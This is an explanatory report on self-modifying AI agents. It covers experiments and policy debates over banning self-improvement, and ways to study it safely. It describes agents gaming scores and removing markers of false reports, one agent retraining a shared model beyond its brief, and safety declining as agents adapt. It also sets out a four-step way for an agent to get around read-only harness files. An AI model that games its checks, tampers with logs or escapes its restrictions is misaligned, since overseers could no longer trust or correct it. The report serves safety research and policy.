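The models did much better when the prompt told them to assess a project's safety first. The most cautious model then refused 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. So the models could recognize much of the malicious code but mostly did not look for it unless told to. Each model judged only a text copy of the project, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would do with a security scanner or a chance to run the code in isolation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

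### An agent that replaced its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an agent that changed its model instead of its harness. Irregular set up two copies of an open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download). One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

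The application translated plain-language requests into a database query language called kelp. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent decided that the model was causing the errors, trained it further and installed the new version. This changed both the application and all future copies of the agent.

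The setting was contrived. Irregular had invented kelp, so no model could have learned it in training, and the application initially scored 0% on the test queries. The agent also had everything it needed to replace the model, including the weights, training tools and access to the deployment system. Few maintenance jobs combine all these conditions. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed training without any hint, but completed the whole replacement less reliably.

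Training is a normal way to teach a model a new language, and the request specified a result without restricting the method, so it would be hard to call the agent disobedient. But updating the model to repair one application affected everything that used the same model. In further tests, Irregular showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. Another update removed a learned refusal. Irregular was watching for these effects, but a company with the same setup might notice only that its application had started to work.

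The experiment is weak evidence about agents that can edit only their harness, because those agents cannot make this change. It matters more for companies that run their own models and reuse one model for several jobs, because a repair made for one job could remove a safety behavior from all of them.

### Safety that declines as agents improve

In other experiments, Shao and colleagues let agents adapt to ordinary work, with no hostile code or leaked answer, and tested the agents' safety before and after. They call harmful changes that arise this way "misevolution". The last column of the table gives the result after they added a short warning to the prompt, such as to treat stored memories as references and not as rules.

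| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stored lessons from fixing bugs | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| A search revised the agent's workflow | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| The agent received records of past cases and their ratings | Choices that went against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

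In the first experiment, the agent could change only its memory. It spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrote down strategies that might help it solve more of them. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests. Not every request it stopped refusing led to harmful code, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline agent had no memory, so it is unclear whether the strategies caused the drop in refusals or whether any long text about completing coding work would have had a similar effect.

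The workflow experiment is the closest to an agent rewriting its own code, because the workflow was a program. An automated search called AFlow revised it for 20 rounds to raise its score on short programming problems. In the winning version, the model wrote three answers and another step selected one. That step tended to select more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

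A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each of the three answers has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the last step picks a refusal only if all three are refusals. The workflow would then refuse 0.363³ = 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Real answers to the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that a workflow can become much less safe without any change to the model or any edit that looks dangerous. DGM also evolved an agent that makes several attempts and chooses among them, which could have the same side effect.

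The third experiment tested whether past success could mislead an agent. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and their ratings. In one kind of failure, a service agent offered unrequested refunds because earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the 71.8% is the failure rate on cases designed to mislead the models.

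In a longer simulation, the agent gathered its own experience over 100 rounds of customer service. Its behavior on ten test queries stayed stable until round 60, then worsened sharply. Shortly before, the agent had given a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request and received a high rating. This was a small simulation with one model, but it suggests that a single misleading success can be enough to cause such a decline, and that good behavior over 50 rounds does not guarantee good behavior in the next ten.

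Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write their own tools. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, the first task prompted the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files, and the second gave it a reason to reuse the tool where security mattered, such as on an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, with a range from 56% to 76%. The tool was faulty in about half of these failures, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Models also write insecure code when they are not building reusable tools, so the 65.5% does not show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

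The scores that guided these agents measured only fixed bugs, working programs or satisfied customers, so the researchers found the decline only because they ran separate safety tests. In other experiments, which Roesner and Kohno cite, Shi and colleagues also found that safety can degrade during self-evolution, and that even limited supervision by simulated people reduced the problem substantially. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size in current agents is uncertain because the percentages come from older models and from tests that concentrate on risky situations.

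### Sorting the failures by cause

These failures have four main causes. The first is a score that measures something other than what people want. The second is an evaluator that the agent can access, which lets it find the answers or alter the records that determine its score. The third is untrusted input, which comes from someone who may want the agent to behave badly. The fourth is permissions so broad that the agent can make a change nobody intended to authorize.

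| Failure | Main cause | Agents that could have the same failure |
|---|---|---|
| An agent removed the markers of false reports | Reachable evaluator | Agents that can edit the code that records their actions |
| An agent read test answers in the Git history | Reachable evaluator | Any agent that can run commands there |
| Agents learned an insecure habit from an outsider's tests | Untrusted input | Agents that save changes based on test results, in text or code |
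| Agents accepted malicious code as tools | Untrusted input | Any agent that installs outside software |
| An agent replaced the model it shared with an application | Too wide a permission | Any agent with the weights, training tools and power to install a new model |
| A revised workflow refused fewer harmful requests | Poor score | Any agent with such a workflow, even if an engineer designed it |
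| An agent offered refunds to earn high ratings | Poor score | Any agent that learns from its ratings |

Some cases have more than one cause. The outsider's tests, for example, were untrusted input, but they changed the agents only because the agents' scores depended on them. The search that removed the markers also relied on a score that could not distinguish honest agents from those that merely showed no evidence of dishonesty.

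Agents can game a score without modifying themselves. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) tested 13 coding agents on 34 tasks with a public score that the agents could see and a private score that they could not. Agents exploited the public score in 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), including at least one run on every task, and 12 of the 13 agents did it. Many of the GPT-based agents exploited the score early and stopped soon after it was perfect, so they had little opportunity for real improvement on the private score.

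Self-modification can make such a failure last. An ordinary agent that copies an answer starts the next task with its harness unchanged. A self-modifying agent can write the trick into its harness, where later versions inherit it. An exploit found once by chance can then become standard behavior, even if the model would rarely have thought of it again.

A failure can also persist when an agent adapts only through text, as the refund habit did in the agent's memory. An agent that modifies its own code can also change the parts of the harness that record or restrict its actions. Of the failures in the table, only the removal of the markers required this ability.

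## Should agents be forbidden to rewrite their own code?

Of the failures just described, only the removal of the markers depended on an agent's ability to edit its own code. Supporters of a ban worry more about what stronger agents might do. The scope of a ban also matters, because politicians who want to ban "self-improving AI" often mean models that train themselves or their successors, which is a different practice from editing a harness.

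### Four possible rules

A government, or a company setting its own policy, could ban research on self-modifying agents, allow the research but ban deployment to users, require a person to approve each change, or restrict agents only once their capabilities reach a set threshold. The table shows how each rule would apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and to MOSS, the system that repaired an OpenClaw assistant.

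| Rule | Researchers who run DGM for 80 rounds | A user whose assistant repairs itself with MOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on research | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the ban also covers use |
| Ban on deployment | Allowed in the laboratory | Forbidden |
| Human approval of each change | Allowed if someone approves every edit | Allowed, since MOSS asks before it installs a repair |
| Capability threshold | Allowed while the agents stay below it | Allowed while the assistant stays below it |

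A ban on research alone would stop the people most likely to keep records and look for faults, while others kept using agents that rewrite their own code. Anyone who wants to ban the research will therefore probably want to restrict use as well.

### Who wants which rule

The best-known call for human approval came from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. Participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this to both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

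The wording does not specify whether a person must approve each change or only the process that produces the changes. A researcher who starts an 80-round DGM run has approved the process but not any particular edit. "Assistance" may also require more than approval, since a MOSS user who accepts a finished repair has approved it without helping to make it.

The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting, adds that developers must show this to the authorities in their own country.

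The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers developed much of the theory of tiling agents, wants to restrict research directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit AI training and dangerous AI research but preserve access to current, safe applications. Such a treaty would limit harness research if governments classed it as dangerous.

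Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has made the plainest demand for a ban in the US Congress. "We need to stop, ban self-improving AI," he said in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Later that month he announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. According to a summary relayed in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without a person's involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

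Khanna's target is narrower than this summary suggests. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports a television interview in which he defined that target as AI that trains itself instead of being trained by people, and said that nobody can build this yet. Simple versions do exist, such as the agent in Irregular's experiment and the model that rewrote a copy of its own weights. Khanna presumably fears AI that improves itself repeatedly, which neither of these did.

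Khanna also supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on September 3 with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that humans cannot control and pause advanced development until a new agency has set safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company. The bill's summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that someone can easily modify to do so.

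Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The bill's phrase about easy modification makes this problem worse because, as DGM's results show, a new harness can greatly raise a model's score. A model could be legal with its original harness and fall under the ban once someone found a better one.

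*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills that would each let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The MONITOR Act comes closest of the three to a conditional ban on deployment because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the July version scaled a company's duties to what its systems could do and gave the lightest duties to companies that only used other firms' AI.

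The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals with self-improvement most directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

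AI companies have mainly favored thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers AI self-improvement among other capabilities, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability. A model that reaches "Critical" capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined key terms, such as a "superhuman" research scientist, or the protections it would require at the Critical level. It also notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. This is a serious weakness, because the company selling the model then decides alone whether the model has reached a threshold.

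According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI also proposed in June 2026 that the government's CAISI treat recursive self-improvement as urgent and evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would have no power to block their deployment.

In March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI research, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for models that could dramatically speed up the rate of effective scaling. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. But Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review.

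Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, and he recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. Casar responded by calling again for a ban.

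Nearly all of these proposals concern the training and release of frontier models. Khanna's agency would focus on models from four companies, and Amodei's waiting period would not affect someone who asks an assistant to rewrite its own screen layout. The IDAIS red line is the main exception, because it applies to any AI system that improves itself.

### The case for a ban

Agents can change code much faster than people can check it. In one of the experiments described earlier, an agent wrote, tested and merged a change in 56 seconds. At that pace, it could make about 64 changes in an hour. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, reviewing them all would take almost 11 hours. That agent had only one change accepted in 17 rounds, so the real load was far lower, but a more capable agent might have most of its changes accepted.

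Software companies already show signs of this strain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. Human review also became less common at the company that told its developers to double their output.

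If an agent must get approval before changing its own code, unreviewed changes wait in a queue instead of taking effect. But a long queue puts pressure on reviewers to approve changes they haven't read. Someone who expects reviewers to give in has a reason to prefer a ban, because the approval rule would then let unreviewed changes take effect.

Supporters of a ban also fear that small gains will compound. If each version of an agent is slightly better at producing the next, progress could speed up before anyone recognizes it, and a ban imposed only after proof of acceleration could come too late. Gains in the experiments on harness editing have leveled off, so those experiments give this fear little direct support. The evidence from AI companies is more worrying. The Straits Times reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly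 twice as fast with help from AI. That finding covers the company's whole research effort, in which people still choose the goals and new models bring much of the gain.

Published methods also reach people who take fewer precautions than the researchers did. A laboratory may test its agents in a sandbox and save every version, but someone who downloads the same program can run it on a computer that holds bank passwords and work email. This takes little skill, since the instruction to the meta agent in *Hyperagents* is one line long. The argument applies more to publication than to research, and a ban could not withdraw methods already published, though it could slow the release of better ones.

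Researchers should be most troubled by the argument that safety results from weak agents may not hold for strong ones. In the Cybernews article, Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, compares the problem to five-year-olds hiding cookies from another child. The hiding place may work for now, but the child will grow up and find ways to reach the cookies that the five-year-olds couldn't have imagined. The answer leak in the Polyglot tests looks like a small example, because a researcher who had watched only the older models could easily have concluded that the test environment was secure.

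These arguments are stronger because a government can lift an unnecessary ban after the public has lost some years of useful software, while the harm from mistakenly allowing agents to rewrite themselves may be permanent. Khanna makes a related point when he urges governments to act before companies can build AI that trains itself. The contrast is weaker for harness editing than for training, because an owner can usually restore an earlier harness. A ban could also delay discoveries that make agents safer, and that delay might do permanent harm too.

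### The case for permitting study

Anyone with a coding agent and the source code of a harness can already ask the agent to change the harness, and users of Pi and OpenClaw do so routinely. A ban on research would leave these users with the same tools and less knowledge of how the tools fail. A research team found and published DGM's removal of the markers, and two security researchers found the answer leak. A home user would have been much less likely to notice either problem.

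Changes to a harness are also a relatively safe form of self-improvement to study, because people can read and reverse them more easily than changes to weights. That makes them a sensible place to start learning how self-modifying systems go wrong. This advantage shrinks as the edits multiply, because nobody may ever read an archive of thousands of versions.

Researchers also need real examples to test safeguards on. DGM's developers took two precautions against tampering that sounded reasonable, but an agent got around both.

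*We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, before today's coding agents existed. It argued that ordinary programming tools had made self-modification testable, and that the safety problems people expected from advanced AI might appear first in ordinary applications. A later comment outlined a small experiment in which a research group would write a formal specification for a program that learns to do a simple job, then let the program modify itself at one or more levels.

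Another participant could not think of an experiment with the AI of the time that would show anything not already obvious, though they allowed that one might exist. Later experiments have mostly resolved this doubt. A search for better programming workflows produced one that refused far fewer harmful requests, though nothing in the edit looked dangerous. This result was much less obvious in advance than the risk that an agent might game its score.

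The DGM paper and *Hyperagents* both support continuing the research under conditions. Both describe running the agents in sandboxes with human oversight, and both discuss the risks. DGM's developers also hope that self-improvement can make agents safer, which was the purpose of the experiment that went wrong. The researchers have an obvious interest in this position, since a ban would end their work, and Sakana AI is a company as well as a research group. Still, they reported the failure themselves and published enough of their work for outsiders to find other failures. Under a ban, anyone who continued the research anyway would be less likely to be this open.

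Some kinds of study may not be worth their risk. Letting an agent edit its screen layout is very different from letting a frontier model retrain itself. The case for study is good when the agent edits only the harness around a fixed model, and it weakens as the agent gains access to weights, money or the open internet. Recent incidents are a reason for caution. MeriTalk lists cases from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet during tests and got into other organizations' systems.

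### Could anyone enforce a ban?

The LessWrong discussion also contains the main argument that a ban is unenforceable. One commenter points out that self-modification is a special case of running arbitrary code, because the agent runs a modified copy of itself. To do this, the commenter says, the agent must either reach the internet, for example to rent a server for the new program, or exploit a security flaw. Experts have studied for decades how to stop programs from running arbitrary code, and they still find new flaws every year.

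For a coding agent the problem is even harder than this, because running code is its job. Suppose the owner makes every file of the harness read-only. The agent could still get around the restriction in four steps:

1. Copy the harness into a new folder.
2. Edit the copy.
3. Start the copy, with the same access to the model.
4. Stop running.

A modified version has replaced the agent, even though the agent changed none of its own code. This required no security flaw and no internet access beyond the agent's existing connection to the model. To prevent it, the owner would have to stop the agent from running programs, which would make it useless for most programming, or stop the programs it starts from reaching the model. The second restriction is practical, but it takes more care than changing a file permission.

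The argument is about what an agent can do, but a law applies to people and companies. A government could forbid companies to sell agents with a self-editing feature even if skilled users could still build one. Such a law could reduce the practice without ending it, as many laws do, but its effect would depend mainly on whether anyone noticed violations.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem of restricting AI self-improvement with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. Satellites cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving itself, and a data center where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is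 answering users' questions.

Harness edits would be even harder to detect. The agent's requests would look much like those from any other programming job to the company that supplies the model. An inspector who searched the user's computer might find an edited harness but not be able to tell whether the user or the agent made the changes.

Enforcement looks more feasible inside the few companies that train frontier models. Khanna's bill would place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory and create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards or logging. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. People on site can see things hidden from outside observers, and employees can report violations. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies have signed an open letter asking the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research.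 In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend preparing such tools now, along with policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown.

A ban on harness editing would thus mostly restrict companies and universities that publish their work, while private users could ignore it. Supporters of the ban can reply that private users depend on published methods, so it would still slow the spread of better ones. That is probably true of elaborate searches like DGM's, but not of small private changes, which a user can make with just an ordinary coding agent.

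### Does a blurred boundary defeat a ban?

Even with perfect monitoring, an inspector would have to decide what counts as an agent rewriting itself. Three agents could improve one another in a circle without any of them editing its own code. An agent could also keep its code unchanged but store so many instructions in memory that it behaves like a different program. A company whose engineers accept nearly everything a model writes may have less control over its product than a MOSS user who reads each repair.

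A rule can be useful even if some cases are unclear. Tax authorities treat repairs to a building differently from improvements, although plenty of work falls in between. But unclear cases matter if the rule forbids many harmless acts or allows dangerous ones. The table applies the IDAIS red line, Khanna's ban as Stan summarizes it, and a narrower rule to six cases. The narrower rule, invented for this comparison, forbids an agent from changing its permission checks, its activity logs, the tests that judge it or its model's weights unless a person approves that specific change.

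| Case | IDAIS red line | Khanna's ban | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent saves a note about date formats | Arguably forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An agent changes its screen layout at the user's request | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| DGM runs for 80 rounds unattended | Depends on whether approval of the whole run is enough | Unclear, since the model stays the same | Allowed, except for edits to logs and similar controls |
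| An agent removes a permission check that slows it down | Unclear, since this may not be an "improvement" | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| An agent retrains its own model and installs the result | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Engineers review and accept a release that a model wrote | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The broadest wording does worst on the two cases that should be easiest. It could forbid a harmless note, and it might miss the removal of a permission check, because weakening an agent's restraints is not clearly an improvement. Khanna's wording on containment and shutdown controls handles the permission check better because it refers to the part of the system that changes. The narrower rule also covers logs and tests, so it would have forbidden removing DGM's markers.

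The blurred boundary is therefore a good argument against banning all self-modification but a poor one against a rule about specific controls. Developers can list the files that hold the permission checks and see whether those files have changed. In a badly organized program the list may be long, because a permission check can depend on code in many other files.

A narrow rule would also miss some unsafe changes, however well it was drafted. The workflow that refused fewer harmful requests had no changes to its permissions, logs or weights, so its designers would have obeyed the rule and still ended up with a less safe agent. A broad ban would have prevented this, as would a safety test of the finished workflow.

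### What evidence should change people's minds?

The disagreement is partly about values. People differ on how much risk to accept for better software, and on whether developers should have to prove a practice safe or governments should have to prove it dangerous. IDAIS puts the burden on developers, and no experiment can show whether that is right. But each policy also depends on a factual premise that could turn out to be false.

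| Policy | Factual premise | A finding that should move a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Ban research | Lessons from weak agents do not carry over to strong ones | Safeguards developed on weak agents keep working, unchanged, through several generations of stronger models |
| Ban deployment | Ordinary users will miss harmful changes that a laboratory would catch | Over several years, self-modified agents cause no more serious incidents than unmodified ones in similar use |
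| Require approval of each change | Reviewers can recognize harmful changes at the rate agents produce them | Reviewers approve many of the harmful changes that researchers have planted among ordinary ones |
| Set capability thresholds | Tests detect a dangerous capability before it causes harm | Agents that tested below the threshold cause serious harm by modifying themselves |
| Permit study with safeguards | Experiments produce protections that work outside the laboratory | Years of research reveal new failures but no protection that holds up against a stronger model |

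Researchers could test the premise behind human approval within weeks by planting harmful edits in realistic changes and measuring how many the reviewers catch as their workload grows. The premise behind a research ban would take longer to test because the test requires new generations of models, and a complete ban would forbid the test. Supporters of such a ban could allow an exception for safety tests of existing agents, since otherwise they could learn that they were wrong only from people who ignored the ban.

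Evidence of acceleration should also affect several of these positions. If later meta agents in a run were steadily better at making improvements than earlier ones, supporters of permitted study would have reason to accept tighter limits, even if no agent had yet caused harm. If the gains kept leveling off across stronger models and longer runs, the fear of compounding would be a weaker reason to ban harness editing. It would still be a reason to restrict models that train their successors, because a limit on what an agent can gain by changing its harness is weak evidence of what it could gain by changing its weights.

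## How can code self-modification be studied safely?

Researchers can restrict what a self-modifying agent can access and test each change before the agent relies on it. Published experiments do both, but their precautions mainly protect the researchers' own computers and results. Anyone who plans to use the changed agent also needs a way to decide which changes to keep and what to run when a change fails.

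### Precautions in published experiments

In *Hyperagents*, all the code that agents write runs inside containers, a common kind of sandbox, with no general internet access. Limits on time, memory and computation stop programs that run out of control. The researchers keep the final test tasks away from the agents. They log every prompt, tool call, output, code change and score, and have released the logs. They also report human oversight throughout, but their safety discussion gives no details.

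The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) ran with no network access. According to Liu and colleagues, its agents could not write to the host computer's files.

| Precaution | Failure it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated container | A faulty edit deletes files on the researcher's computer | Misuse of anything inside the container, such as test answers in a project's Git history |
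| No general network access | The agent downloads a published solution or contacts outside systems | Answers or harmful code already in the container |
| Limits on time, memory and computation | An edit starts an endless loop or uses up the budget | Harm that takes little computation |
| Hidden test tasks | The agent fits itself to the tasks that decide its final score | Gaming of the practice score that guides the search |
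| Full logs | Researchers overlook how an agent got its score, as they might have when DGM removed its markers | Faults that nobody looks for |
| Human oversight | A run continues after it has gone wrong | Changes that arrive faster than a person can read them |

These precautions apply during the experiment and don't establish that an evolved agent is safe to use afterward. Liu and colleagues did no dedicated safety audit of their evolved agents and call for a fresh safety review before anyone gives such an agent access to production systems, outside services or storage beyond its container.

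### What the agent may edit

The main design choice is which parts of the system an agent can change. A hyperagent may rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow. It may also rewrite its logging, so researchers cannot rely on the agent's records alone. DGM's agents, for example, defeated a check by changing the record that the scoring program read.

The agent should not be able to change the evaluator, the permission checks, the logs that people review, or the rollback mechanism. These can run as a separate program, under a different user account or on another computer. For example, the agent's own code can prepare a request to delete a folder in any way, but the outside program deletes the folder only after checking the permission and recording the request. If the agent later reports that it ran six tests, the evaluator can check this against the commands in the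 outside log.

The outside program has to be the only route to the model, the user's accounts and anything else that needs protection. Making the harness files read-only would not be enough, because the agent could start an edited copy of itself. The outside program should also handle rollback, since an agent that fails to start cannot restore its own earlier version.

This division makes the agent somewhat less flexible. For example, if a permission check runs after a command instead of before it, a person has to repair the fault because the agent can't. Fixed parts may also hold back research. *Hyperagents* suggests that progress may have leveled off partly because the tasks and the evaluation never changed, and it proposes letting future agents change more of the search, the evaluation and eventually the environment they run in.

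So far, agents seem to lose little when parts of the system are fixed. When hyperagents could write their own rule for choosing parents, they did no better than with the handmade rule. That was only one component, and a better evaluator might help more. But if agents can edit their tests, researchers need another evaluator to tell whether the tests got better or just easier. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose changes to the fixed parts as pull requests, which a person reviews before they take effect.

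### How MOSS releases a change

Laboratory systems rarely have to replace an agent while someone is using it. MOSS does, so Cai and colleagues added controls that apply when a new version is released.

MOSS replays the failed tasks in temporary containers that run the same build the user would receive. The containers have no connection to the live assistant or the user's data, so a bad repair can do little damage at this stage. For the same reason, the replay can miss faults that depend on the user's real files or conversations.

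When MOSS requests approval in the chat to install a repair, the user can have the assistant show the plan, the changed code and the test results. But the explanation and the install command usually both pass through the assistant, which might misread a casual "sounds good" and install code the user hasn't examined. A confirmation screen outside the assistant would fix this weakness.

After approval, a supervising program outside the container restarts the assistant with the new code and monitors it for up to 90 seconds. Every five seconds, the supervisor checks that the assistant has signaled within the last 30 seconds that it is still running, that its container is running, and that two status commands succeed. Three passes in a row complete the installation, so a new version can qualify about ten seconds after its first pass. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to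 work. It looks up that version in an independent record rather than the installation request, so an outdated request can't cause repeated failed restorations.

A health check of this kind shows only that the program is running. The assistant could pass while giving wrong answers, skipping a permission check, or containing a fault that appears only when a weekly job runs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair can pass the replay and still make the live assistant worse.

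Rollback is limited too, because it leaves in place any false memories that the faulty version saved. The user's conversations, memories and passwords are stored separately, and MOSS carries them over unchanged from one version to the next, which keeps the user from losing them.

MOSS also gives the outside coding agent more freedom than the assistant it edits. The coding agent runs directly on the host computer because it needs the network and development tools there. Researchers who wanted the isolation of the MGM experiments would have to confine the coding agent too.

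### How much can tests establish?

Proof-checked changes can guarantee a few precisely stated properties, but most of what users care about still requires testing. Suppose a changed assistant gets through 300 independent safety trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A much higher rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3/*n* for *n* clean trials, which gives 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. An assistant that handles 50 similar requests a day and fails at 1% of them would fail about every other day.

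The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated requests.

Repeated edits add to the risk. If each accepted edit independently has a 1% chance of introducing a hidden fault, the chance that 80 of them introduce at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. This 1% differs from the failure rate above, which measures how often one finished version fails.

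| Chance of a hidden fault per edit | After 10 edits | After 80 edits | After 300 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the total chance of introducing a fault at 5% over 80 edits, the chance per edit would have to be about 1 in 1,560. Few testing programs could establish a rate that low. Later tests may catch some of the faults, so the table shows how often faults enter the code, not how many remain.

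Small declines in safety can also build up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which each generation is 1% less safe than the one before, and after 50 generations the loss is about 40%. Comparing each version only with its parent would probably miss this. If the seed refuses 95% of harmful requests, researchers would need roughly 9,000 test requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a single 1% drop. After 20 such drops, the refusal rate would be 78%, and researchers could distinguish it from the seed's with about 60 requests per version. Researchers should therefore compare every new version with the seed as well as with its parent.

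### Putting a limit on mistaken acceptances

Researchers can also limit the chance of error over a whole run, with each decision using up part of that limit. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests and limits the chance of ever accepting an edit that is not an improvement. A 5% limit spread evenly over 80 edits would allow each edit an error chance of only 0.0625%. A standard this strict will reject many good edits unless researchers run a great many tests.

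Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted edits that make the agent unacceptably worse. Their method, TRUST, runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks. A measure of evidence starts at 1, rises when the new version does better and falls when it does worse. TRUST accepts the edit if the evidence reaches 1/*α*. If every round gets an equal part of the error budget,

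*α* = (*q* / *T*) × (*R* + 1)

where *q* is the total error budget, *T* the number of rounds, and *R* the number of edits accepted so far. With a 10% budget and 80 rounds, the evidence for the first accepted edit has to reach 800. After nine acceptances it has to reach only 80, because one bad edit would then be a smaller share of the total. In practice, a language model adjusts each round's part of the budget, so that promising edits face a lower bar.

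Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems. When the search accepted any edit with a higher score, 45.59% of the accepted edits actually made the agent worse. With TRUST, the figure was 2.78%. The largest drop in performance during a run also shrank from an average of about 5 percentage points to less than 0.1.

Some bad changes pass validation by luck, and others pass because they overfit to reused validation tasks. TRUST requires more evidence when tasks are reused, but its guarantee holds only if the extra evidence is enough to correct for the overfitting.

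Researchers would need to adapt TRUST before using it to test safety. An edit that removes a slow permission check may really raise the task score, and TRUST would be right to accept it by that standard, so safety needs its own score. TRUST can also tolerate a small loss per edit. With a tolerance of one point, each of 80 edits could lower the score by slightly less than a point without counting as an error. A safety test should catch this gradual decline.

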